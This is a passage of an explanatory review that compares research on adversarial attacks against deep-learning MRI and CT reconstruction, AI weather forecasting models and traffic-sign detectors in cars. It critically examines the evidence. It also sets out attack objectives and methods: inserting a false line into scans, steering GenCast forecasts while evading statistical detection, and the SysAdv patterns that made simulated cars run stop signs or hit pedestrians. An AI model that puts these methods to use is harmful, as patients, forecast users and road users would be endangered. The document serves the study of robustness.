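The first term rewards a change in the output, and the second penalises the size of *r*. Another version measures the change from the true image instead of from the network's usual output. The search followed the gradient, and the researchers stopped it early when they wanted a smaller perturbation.

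They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs images from X-rays. They report that tiny perturbations caused severe errors in four of the six. With Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, even an invisible perturbation produced a false image that would be hard to recognise as a technical fault.

Some failures appeared without any search for adversarial changes. When Antun and colleagues added card symbols and letters to the images, a CT network trained only on ellipses erased them, while Deep MRI reproduced them clearly. Of the five networks that could accept extra measurements, three produced worse images when given more. So a network can be stable in one respect but not in another.

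Antun and colleagues also gave the perturbed measurements to classical programs, which were hardly affected. They concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods for a problem that has stable solutions. Their comparison shows that the measurements still contained enough information for a good image. But they had computed every perturbation for a network, so they tested the classical programs only with a transfer attack, which may have failed just because those programs work differently from the networks.

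Testing two programs with an attack designed for only one of them cannot show which is more stable. Suppose program A multiplies an error in the first measurement by 10 and an error in the second by 1, and program B does the reverse. An attack designed for A, limited to a change of 0.1, alters the first measurement. A's image is then off by 1 and B's by 0.1, so B appears ten times as stable. An attack designed for B would make A appear ten times as stable, even though both programs have the same worst-case error.

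### An attack on a classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked total-variation minimisation directly. This is harder than attacking a network because its output is the result of a search. They wrote out the steps of that search as one long calculation and followed the gradient back through it. For each reconstruction method, they looked for the disturbance of the measurements, within a fixed size limit, that caused the largest error in the image.

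The table gives their average errors on 30 knee images, as a percentage of the size of the true image. The random noise and the attack were each 2.5% of the size of the measurements. ItNet is a network that, like VarNet, repeatedly corrects its image to fit the measurements.

| Method | Nothing added | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 8.65% | 12.96% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.27% | 9.84% |
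| ItNet | 7.08% | 7.22% | 9.20% |

The attack raised the error of total variation, the classical method, by 4.6 percentage points, and the errors of the two networks by 1.7 and 2.1. Total variation blurred fine details, while the networks kept the image sharp but added tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. An average error doesn't reflect this difference, and a doctor may find a sharp false vessel harder to recognise as an error than a blur.

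The networks had a smaller lead on other tasks. On simulated images of ellipses, an attack of 8% caused an error of 20.7% for total variation and between 19.0% and 21.0% for five networks. With an attack of 0.5%, total variation did better than all five. Genzel and colleagues therefore claim only that in every setting, some networks were at least as robust as the classical method.

They suggest that a difference in training explains part of their disagreement with Antun and colleagues. They had added random noise to their training measurements, and when they left it out, one network's error rose steeply under strong attacks. They believe the networks in the earlier study were trained without noise. The lack of noise can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues state that one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, was trained with added noise.

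Stability also depends on which frequencies the scanner skips. Genzel and colleagues mostly used measurements along lines through the centre of the frequency pattern. When they switched to parallel lines, both total variation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scanner measured more of the frequencies (23% instead of 17%).

A stable reconstruction does not protect a program that reads the image afterwards. Genzel and colleagues connected several reconstruction methods to a classifier of handwritten digits and attacked the whole chain. In their example, the reconstructed digit still looked like a 9, but the classifier misclassified it, whether the reconstruction came from a network or from total variation.

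### Why separate attacks still give no firm ranking

Darestani and colleagues computed separate attacks for four methods: U-Net, VarNet, ℓ1-minimisation and ConvDecoder, a network fitted to each new scan without training data. They used ten knee images at 4x acceleration and perturbations up to 8% of the size of the measurements. For ℓ1-minimisation and ConvDecoder, which involve no training, they adjusted the image and the perturbation together so that the image fitted the perturbed measurements but differed as much as possible from the true image.

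Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations computed for it. Perturbations computed for a trained network such as the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1-minimisation, as Antun and colleagues had found for classical methods. But perturbations computed for ℓ1-minimisation also had little effect on the U-Net. Researchers who had attacked only the classical method could have concluded that networks were more stable.

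ConvDecoder seemed slightly more robust than the U-Net and ℓ1-minimisation, and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods on this basis because none of the searches is certain to find the worst perturbation. In the example with programs A and B, a search on B might stop at an error of 0.6 and miss the true maximum of 1. B would then appear more stable than A although it is not.

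The same problem affects the figures from Genzel and colleagues. Their attack shows that the average worst-case error is at least 12.96% for total variation and at least 9.84% for the U-Net. Proving that the U-Net is more robust would also require an upper limit on its error that is below 12.96%. They acknowledge that they can't prove their search found the maximum. As evidence that it works well, they note that the gap between the effects of attacks and random noise was similar across methods, and that the search detected the network made unstable by training without noise.

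An attack computed for one method can also work on others. On the ellipse images, Genzel and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for ItNet produced the same false ellipses in total variation reconstructions, but perturbations computed for total variation did not transfer to the networks. In *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Zhang, Jia and colleagues computed an attack on one conventional method for scanners with several receiver coils, and two other conventional methods also failed under it. Their evidence consists of example images without error figures. They also attacked a network that alternates between learned steps and steps that fit the image to the measurements. A single learned step hardly changed the attacked image, but a single fitting step visibly damaged it, which suggests that the weakness lay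 mainly in the fitting steps, which conventional methods also use.

Attacks can also carry over to newer kinds of network. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, tested a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps. A perturbation of 1%, computed on a different network, made the model distort the grey matter in a brain scan. They suggest that total variation might resist such perturbations better, but they did not test this.

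### New scanners, new body parts and small injuries

Attacks are one way to test for instability, but hospitals are more likely to encounter scans that differ from the training data. Darestani and colleagues tested the same four methods on three such changes. They switched from knee scans in the public fastMRI collection to Stanford knee scans made with another technique, switched from knees to brains and from brains to knees, and selected 100 knee images that a fifth network had reconstructed worst.

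All four methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, so the best method before a change was usually still the best afterwards. ℓ1-minimisation was affected even though it doesn't learn from scans. Someone still has to choose its λ, and a value that suits one collection may suit another less well.

VarNet might perform somewhat worse in a hospital than this result suggests. The Stanford scans had a different frequency resolution, and Darestani and colleagues corrected for this by hand before the comparison because VarNet was particularly sensitive to it. They also found that VarNet and the U-Net left visible artefacts in some brain images after being trained on knee scans.

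For small injuries and other abnormalities, they measured the error only in the affected region of 22 knee images. VarNet was the most accurate, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1-minimisation, the same order as for overall image quality. In one scan from a public fastMRI competition, however, every network failed to show a small tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Genzel and colleagues note that such failures may sometimes result from the skipped measurements, since no program can reliably recover a detail that the scanner has not recorded.

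### A false line in the scan

The attacks described so far make the image as wrong as possible in any way they can. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to insert one chosen detail, a short white line in the middle of the scan. They drew the line on the network's normal output to make a target image *t*, and looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

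$$\frac{\|m\odot(f(y+\delta)-t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(f(y+\delta)-f(y))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

The mask *m* is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term makes the line appear, and the second keeps the rest of the image unchanged. Dividing each term by the number of pixels in its region prevents the much larger background from dominating.

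They attacked pretrained versions of the U-Net and VarNet on fastMRI knee and brain scans, using 150 steps and changing each measured value by at most 10⁻⁶. Whether that limit is small depends on the scale of the measurements, so they also compared the rough images before and after the attack, which differed by an average of 1% to 2%. The networks' outputs changed far more, from 10% for VarNet to 76% for the U-Net, both on brain scans. The U-Net's results on brain scans varied widely.

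These figures show that the networks magnified the disturbance, but not how often a convincing line appeared. Buğday and colleagues give no attack success rate, and they judged the example images themselves. They treat a final loss of about 10⁻⁸ as a sign of success. A loss near zero should mean that the image outside the line hardly changed, yet they also describe distortions far from the line, including changes to the shape of the knee joint. The loss means little on its own because it depends on the scale of the pixel values.

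They then asked whether a hospital could detect the false details without an undisturbed scan for comparison. They reconstructed each scan with both total variation and a network, and compared the two images using three standard quality scores. The scores for attacked and normal scans overlapped almost entirely, so no threshold would separate them reliably. These scores summarise the whole image, and a line 40 pixels long and 2 wide covers less than 0.1% of a 320 by 320 pixel image. Comparing small regions might work better, but they did not try it.

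Buğday and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size as their attack, so their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that false details can easily arise in practice from noise alone. Genzel and colleagues included this control in their knee experiment, where the attack increased the error at least 15 times as much as random noise did. Their networks were different, though, and had been trained with noise, so the result may not hold for the networks that Buğday and colleagues attacked.

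Random noise can produce a false detail. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) drew 100 random perturbations and picked by eye the one that most degraded the image reconstructed by the Deep MRI network. The network added a dark area absent from the original image, while a classical method given the same measurements did not. This shows that such errors are possible in one network, but a case chosen as the worst of 100 is little evidence of how often they occur.

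Some evidence comes from clinical scans that were not attacked. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep-learning product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the scan sequences, but 84.8% contained artefacts that the standard scans lacked, and some of these could be mistaken for disease. The study changed both the scanning speed and the reconstruction method, so it doesn't show how a classical program would have handled the same accelerated measurements.

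### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

Any accurate method can be expected to be somewhat unstable, for a mathematical reason. Suppose the scanner in the two-pixel example also measures one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. This second measurement is 0 for the image (5, 5) and 0.06 for (8, 2). A program that gets both images right must change its output from one to the other when the measurement changes by 0.06. The images are about 4.2 apart, so the program magnifies the change about 70 times. A program that ignores the second measurement and always outputs (5, 5) is perfectly stable here, but it gets (8, 2) wrong.

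Gottschling and colleagues prove that if a method correctly recovers two images that differ mainly in ways the scanner hardly measures, a small disturbance in the measurements can make it produce one image instead of the other. They also show that a network can outperform classical methods in some cases by recovering such details, but that it becomes less stable the more it outperforms them. The argument depends on the measurements and on what the method recovers, so it applies to classical methods as well.

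Noise makes some errors unavoidable. If the noise in the second measurement can reach 0.05, a reading of 0.03 could come from either image. Any single answer the program gives will be at least 2.1 away from one of them. Iagaru and colleagues extend this reasoning to methods that always return realistic images. If such a method is very stable, or if its answers fit the measurements and vary little, it must produce false details for some scans. These details can be almost half as large as the greatest difference between realistic images that fit the same measurements. The scanner has to take more measurements, or different ones, to lower this limit.

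Classical methods have guarantees that most networks lack. For images with few edges and suitable measurements, the error of a total variation reconstruction is at most a constant times the size of the noise. This rules out a sudden collapse, but the constant may be larger than the factor by which a particular network magnifies noise. Scans of real knees and brains fit the assumption of few edges only roughly. So total variation can be provably stable and still lose more accuracy under attack than a U-Net, as it did in the tests by Genzel and colleagues.

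Buğday and colleagues write that most of the literature favours classical methods on stability, but that researchers have not reached a consensus. Experiments show that some networks are clearly unstable, especially some trained without noise, but there is no good evidence that networks as a class are less stable than classical methods. The early studies that suggested this attacked only the networks. Later studies attacked both and found weaknesses in both, but they cannot settle which is more stable because they do not establish an upper limit on each method's error.

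## Can small errors in the observations mislead an AI weather forecast?

Researchers have recently attacked AI weather models with changes smaller than the usual uncertainty in the data, and made the models forecast storms and heat waves that never happened. Such a result could mean that someone with access to the data can steer a forecast. Two separate possibilities are that AI models are more sensitive to small errors than physics-based models, and that ordinary instrument errors will mislead them. The atmosphere itself amplifies small errors, so showing that AI models are unusually sensitive requires a comparison with a physics-based forecast, just as attacks on networks that reconstruct scans needed a comparison with classical methods.

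### From observations to a forecast

A global weather model starts from values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a grid that covers the whole atmosphere at several heights. Because nobody measures these values directly, a procedure called data assimilation estimates them by combining scattered reports from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites with the background, a short forecast made from the previous state.

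The more reliable source gets more weight. Suppose the background gives 16 °C at one location with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 20 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The weights are proportional to the inverse squares of the errors, so the background counts four times as much and the estimate is 16.8 °C. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the estimate rises by only 0.2 °C.

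A physics-based model then uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how the state changes, in steps of seconds or minutes. An AI model learns these changes from decades of past states. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, takes the two latest states and produces the state 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, so it starts with random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two input states. It then uses its output as an input for the next 12-hour step. Different starting noise gives different forecasts, and a group of them, called an ensemble, shows the range of likely weather.

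### Can an insider steer the forecast?

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, looked for small changes to GenCast's two input states that would produce a chosen false forecast two days later. Their search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{A}\big(f(X^{t}+\delta^{t},\,X^{t-1}+\delta^{t-1})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_v=0,\ \ \sigma_v\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every variable } v$$

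Here *f* is the forecast, *Xᵗ* and *Xᵗ*⁻¹ are the input states, and 𝒜 measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's goal, such as high wind over one city. μ*ᵥ* and σ*ᵥ* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes to each variable over the whole grid.

Calculating the gradient through a full two-day forecast takes too much computation, because it would have to pass through 160 runs of the network (four 12-hour steps with 40 denoising steps each). Earlier attacks on diffusion models pick one noise level at random and use a single run of the network to remove all the noise from there. This gives unreliable results for GenCast, because the inputs can change the forecast a lot at a high noise level but only slightly at a low one.

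Imgrund and colleagues drew two noise levels for each 12-hour step, one from each half of the range, and ran the network once for each. This reduced the 160 runs to eight. They updated the perturbation 50 times with new random draws, so it had to work for many starting noises. When they went back to a single noise level, the attack's effect fell to 72% of its former size for temperature, 59% for wind and 34% for rain.

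After every update, a projection sets the mean change of each variable to zero and shrinks the changes if their standard deviation exceeds a limit. The limit is based on the background error, which Imgrund and colleagues estimated by comparing 12-hour forecasts with the states that assimilation later produced. They allowed the attack to raise the total noise by at most 0.25%, which they consider less than a single satellite could contribute. Within that limit, the perturbation can have a standard deviation of about 7% of the background error, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

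Imgrund and colleagues tested the attack on 100 large towns and cities at random times in 2022. With the largest allowed perturbation, the attack raised the forecasts on average by 30.7 metres per second for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for rain over 12 hours. Increasing the noise by about 0.08% on average was enough to push wind and temperature past the threshold for an extreme event, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. They report these averages but no attack success rates. They also write that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this figure seems to refer to the noise level, since the method can alter any of the more than five million values in each state.

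The attack could also hide real events. For Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005, the researchers altered the data from two and a half days before the storm's peak. This lowered the predicted wind at the true landfall site and raised it at another place, where the forecast path moved. The centre of low pressure moved too, although the attack targeted only the wind. Their attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing, because it produced temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question.

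Imgrund and colleagues then asked whether a statistical test could detect the altered data. The test checks whether the total noise is higher than normal, and they assumed the defender knows the normal level exactly. For attacks just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast, the detection rate was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. However, the test doesn't measure how the changes are arranged on the map, so a test for unusual patterns might do better.

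*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits what the attacker can change. Its attack on FourCastNet, another AI model, alters only a few variables within a chosen region, and it penalises unrealistic values and abrupt differences between neighbouring points. In one example it changed only the temperature, and in another only the temperature over South America. Both moved the 24-hour forecast towards a false target, the weather expected after 120 hours. Without the penalty on abrupt differences, the change was visible as a patch on the map. These limits make the altered weather look plausible, but they don't keep the changes as small as measurement errors. A smooth area of false warmth can be far larger in magnitude than any instrument error. The experiment is therefore evidence that an attacker can steer a forecast, but only weak evidence about how sensitive forecasts are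 to small errors.

Both attacks need the model's weights, which the developers of many leading weather models publish. Both change the values on the grid after assimilation, as an insider at a forecasting centre might. A satellite operator could change only the raw data, which assimilation would mix with data from other sources, and would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts came out. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles but did not run the attack through an assimilation system. The experiments therefore show that someone who controls the assimilated state can steer the forecast, but they do not yet show that a satellite operator can do so.

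### How meteorologists search for the most harmful errors

Meteorologists were computing harmful small errors long before AI forecasts existed. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) came to use them in its ensemble, which began regular operation in 1992. An ensemble runs the same model from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts soon diverge, users know the weather is hard to predict that day. Random noise worked poorly for creating the different starting states because the model's built-in smoothing damped it. ECMWF therefore used singular vectors, the small errors that grow fastest over a given period.

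For a small error δ and a short period, the forecast acts on the error almost like multiplication by a matrix *A*. The square of the growth is then

$$\frac{\|A\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}=\frac{\delta^{T}A^{T}A\,\delta}{\delta^{T}\delta}$$

The first singular vector is the δ that makes this ratio largest. The second gives the fastest growth among errors at right angles to the first, and so on. These vectors are the eigenvectors of *AᵀA*, the directions that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The matrix is too large to write out for a real weather model, so ECMWF uses an adjoint model, a program that carries sensitivities backwards from the forecast to the starting state, as backpropagation does for a neural network.

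A small example shows why random errors behave differently. Suppose each forecast step triples an error in one direction and halves it in 99 others. An error of length 1 in the first direction grows to 3, 9 and 27 over three steps. A random error of the same length, spread evenly over all 100 directions, first shrinks to 0.58 and then grows to 0.93 and 2.70. It starts to grow only when the growth in the first direction outweighs the shrinkage in the others.

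The matrix is a good approximation only for small errors and short periods. A later method, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, uses the full forecast model *M* instead:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|$$

This is the worst-case loss within a budget, where the loss is the change in the forecast. Finding it is mathematically an adversarial attack, and researchers do this with a form of projected gradient descent.

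An attacker, however, wants one particular false forecast, while an ensemble needs a varied set of errors that could really be present. Palmer therefore argues for measuring the size of an error by how likely it is, so that a large error counts as small in a place with few observations. ECMWF in practice approximates this with the error's energy. The limit in the GenCast attack is looser in this respect. It fixes only the mean and spread of each variable, so it allows patterns that real instruments and assimilation might almost never produce.

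### Are AI forecasts unusually sensitive?

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a physics-based control in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*. For 12 tropical cyclones, they searched for the perturbation that would most change the five-day forecast of FuXi, an AI model. They kept each perturbation's size close to the estimated error of a normal starting state. They then added the same perturbations to the starting states of WRF, a physics-based model.

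In both models, these perturbations changed the forecast more than random ones of the same size. For Typhoon Chanthu, the forecast position after five days moved by more than 1,400 km in both. A large response to a small, well-chosen error is therefore not unique to AI models. The search used FuXi's gradients, so perturbations chosen specifically for WRF may change its forecast even more.

This doesn't show whether physics-based models share GenCast's weakness. Pu and colleagues removed patterns smaller than about 200 km from the gradient and did not perturb moisture or surface values, while the GenCast attack had no such restrictions. If a physics-based model damped the fine patterns in that attack, GenCast would have a weakness that the physics-based model lacks. Starting a physics-based forecast from the same altered state would test this, but Imgrund and colleagues did not do so.

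Other studies compare how AI and physics-based models respond to typical errors. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, took realistic errors that ECMWF generates by disturbing the observations and the background forecast, and reduced them to a thousandth of their size. In the most detailed version of ICON, a physics-based model, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. This rapid growth of tiny errors, known as the butterfly effect, begins in storm clouds and spreads to larger scales.

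None of the AI models properly reproduced this rapid growth. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed none. GraphCast and GenCast showed some, but Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise, probably from rounding on graphics processors. After about two days, errors grew at similar rates in all the models. The experiment covered a single starting date, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models react too little to tiny errors and respond to larger ones much like physics-based models do.

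Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out the small, fast processes through which tiny errors spread. An AI model learns the average effect of these processes without their instability. The missing instability may even help it forecast. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour time steps continuously, tiny errors grew much faster than in the version with 24-hour steps, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

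*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles from GenCast and three other AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Over distances of thousands of kilometres, the forecasts within each ensemble diverged at similar rates. This is weaker evidence about sensitivity to observations, because forecasts in the AI ensembles differ due to random numbers inside the model, not different starting data.

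So for typical errors, AI models are about as sensitive as physics-based ones or less so. But a model that reacts weakly to typical errors can still react strongly to a few rare patterns of error. Only the cyclone study compares the two kinds of model on errors chosen to do harm, and it found no sign that AI models are worse.

### Would ordinary instrument errors do the same?

Random errors do little harm at first. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, Winkler and Denhard (2025) added random noise to the starting state of the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather every day for three months. The model strongly damped the noise in the first step, and it took about four days to return to its original size. Singular vectors computed for the same model grew from the start, as in the example with 100 directions.

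A rough calculation suggests that ordinary noise is very unlikely to imitate the GenCast attack. If we measure each value's error in units of its usual standard deviation and assume that all the errors are independent, the part of an ordinary error that lies along any one fixed pattern has a typical size of 1. An attack that raises the total noise by 0.08% changes each value by only about 0.04, but over five million values its total length is 0.04 × √5,000,000, or about 90. To match the attack, an ordinary error would have to be about 90 times its typical size along the attack's pattern.

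But real errors are correlated. A badly calibrated satellite sensor can shift all the readings along its path in the same direction, and errors in the background forecast depend on the weather. Some large patterns of error are therefore much more likely than this calculation assumes.

Unattacked forecasts are better evidence of how real errors affect a forecast, because they already start from data that contains them. In the cyclone study, FuXi's and WRF's normal forecasts of Typhoon Chanthu both stayed within 100 km of its true path for five days. A perturbation of about the same size as the usual error moved the predicted storm by more than 1,400 km, so the pattern of the error mattered far more than its size. Over all 12 cyclones, the average five-day error was 272 km for FuXi and 364 km for WRF.

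The evidence thus suggests that ordinary instrument errors won't regularly produce failures like those in the attacks, but it doesn't rule out occasional ones. Palmer notes that even a forecasting system that is good on average will sometimes fail badly when the atmosphere is unusually unstable, citing the storm that hit southern England in October 1987. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday AI forecasts, but think it might matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America.

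## If an attack fools a car's sign detector, does the car fail to stop?

A car can still stop when an attack hides the stop sign in most of the pictures it takes. It takes many pictures every second as it approaches the sign, and its software combines what it finds in them before the car brakes.

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) distinguish component-level from system-level failures. A component-level failure is an error by one model inside the car, such as missing a sign. A system-level failure is behaviour of the whole car that breaks its requirements, such as crossing the stop line. Most research on attacks has measured only component-level failures. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues kept 21 papers on system-level attacks from 9,748 search results, but they excluded many of the others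 because of where they were published.

### From the camera to the brakes

In many driving systems, separate programs handle the steps between the camera and the brakes. A detector looks for objects in each picture. A tracker links detections from one picture to the next and keeps a record of each object. A planner uses these records to choose a path and speed, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

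Detectors make brief mistakes, and the tracker smooths them out. It typically starts a record only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. Autoware, an open-source driving system, requires three detections and five misses, while one research tracker requires four detections and 40 misses. Suppose an attack gives the detector a 90% chance of missing the sign in each picture, independently of the other pictures. The chance that it misses the sign in five given pictures in a row is 59%, but for 40 pictures it is only 1.5%. Against a tracker like the second one, an attack has a much better chance if it keeps the tracker from starting a record.

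The attack also has to work early enough. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker has recorded the sign before the car gets that close, the car can still stop in time.

### Fooled detectors in cars that stopped

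Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car run the sign. They chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which cover a stop sign with a printed pattern so that a detector misses it. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt two of the attacks and used the original researchers' images for the third. Their version of RP2 succeeded 61.0% of the time under the original conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

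They printed full-size signs, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often four detectors found the sign, using at least 400 pictures per rate. In a driving simulator, they then randomly deleted the car's detections of the sign to match these rates. The rest of the simulated driving system was realistic, with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product.

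The simulated car drove ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) for each of five pairs of attack and detector. The attacks' success rates against the detectors, averaged over the distance ranges, were between 5.2% and 71.2%. The car did not cross the stop line in any of the 150 runs.

The table shows how often two of the detectors, YOLOv2 and the newer YOLOv5, found a plain sign and an attacked one.

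| Distance | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP2 attack | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
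| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The FTE attack hides the sign well when the car is more than 30 metres away, but by 20 metres YOLOv5 detects it in almost every picture. The tracker therefore has a record of the sign before the car reaches its braking distance. The same happened with the SIB attack on another detector, YOLOv3. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of the pictures from 15 to 20 metres away.

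The table also shows that the highest component-level figure, 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2, is mostly due to the detector missing signs even without an attack. YOLOv2 can't find even a plain sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine ranges, it missed the plain sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the plain one. For FTE on YOLOv5, the attack success rate was 41%, while the detector missed the plain sign 26% of the time.

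The absence of violations depends partly on the test's assumptions. Wang and colleagues deleted each detection independently, so long streaks of misses were rare. Real misses may come in streaks, for example when the light falls badly on the sign, and a tracker deletes a record after a streak of misses. The car also braked hard. When the researchers limited braking to a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared at 35 mph, the FTE attack led to violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At that rate the car needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 finds even a plain sign in only a quarter of pictures at that distance. The researchers report no runs with a plain sign under gentle braking, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

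### An attack designed for the whole car

The three attacks targeted only a detector, so Wang and colleagues built an adaptive version, SysAdv, that accounts for the rest of the car in two ways.

One change concerns how large the sign appears while the search computes the pattern. Earlier attacks practised on all sizes equally often, but a moving car sees a small, distant sign for much longer than a large, near one. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has a width of *s* = *fL*/*D* in the picture, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, *D* shrinks by the same amount from each picture to the next, so the share of pictures in which the sign has size *s* follows

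$$p(s)\propto\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right|=\frac{fL}{s^2}$$

A sign that appears 30 pixels wide is four times as common as one that appears 60 pixels wide, and SysAdv trains its attack on sizes in these proportions.

The other change narrows the range of distances the pattern is made for. SysAdv leaves out distances where the car is too close to stop and those where the detector would miss even a sign without the pattern. The narrower range also makes it easier to find an effective pattern. In a simulated test of RP2, a pattern made for signs of 30 to 100 pixels had an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for one made for 30 to 416 pixels.

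With both changes, the share of runs with a violation rose from zero to an average of about 70% over six combinations of detector and speed. Neither change had much effect alone, with violations in 20% of runs for the sizes and 28% for the distances. With YOLOv5, the car ran the sign in every run at 35 mph and in 80% at 30 mph, but in only 10% at 25 mph, where the attack also needed an extra adjustment. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the attack has to keep hiding the sign when it is close and looks large.

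The average covers only combinations in which the car always stopped for a plain sign, which is reasonable because a car that sometimes runs a plain sign is a poor test of an attack. This rule excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. Those exclusions are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the researchers report no violations with plain signs at any speed.

The tracker gave less protection when the target was a person. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with an older version of this attack, which targeted only the detector, and in 82% with their own version. They give no rate for an ordinary T-shirt. Still, the experiments show that a chain of programs can compensate for a detector's errors under one attack and fail almost every time under another. A test that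 finds no violations under attacks made for the detector alone is therefore weak evidence about the car's worst case.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the same researchers (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tested real cars. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular brands in the United States. The makers keep their detectors private, so the researchers used transfer attacks, computed on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which gives five functions to attack. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tried each one three times.

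In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In each of the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

The laboratory results did not predict which attacks would work. FTE had the highest transfer rate in the original papers (89.8%) but failed against every car, while RP2 had the lowest (18.9%) but was one of the two attacks that succeeded. A low average success rate across the four cars can thus hide one car's complete failure.

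The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should. This tests the car's whole sign-recognition system, so it goes further than counting misses in single pictures. But the test did not involve braking, so it does not show what a car would do at a junction. The researchers also made only three attempts per combination, and an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three in about 30% of cases.

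Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four brands.

### How spatial memorisation helps and harms

One reason for the low success rate may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. After detecting a sign, the system stores its type and position until the car has passed that position, however long this takes. An ordinary tracker deletes its record within about three seconds.

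To test this, the researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there, while the fourth never did.

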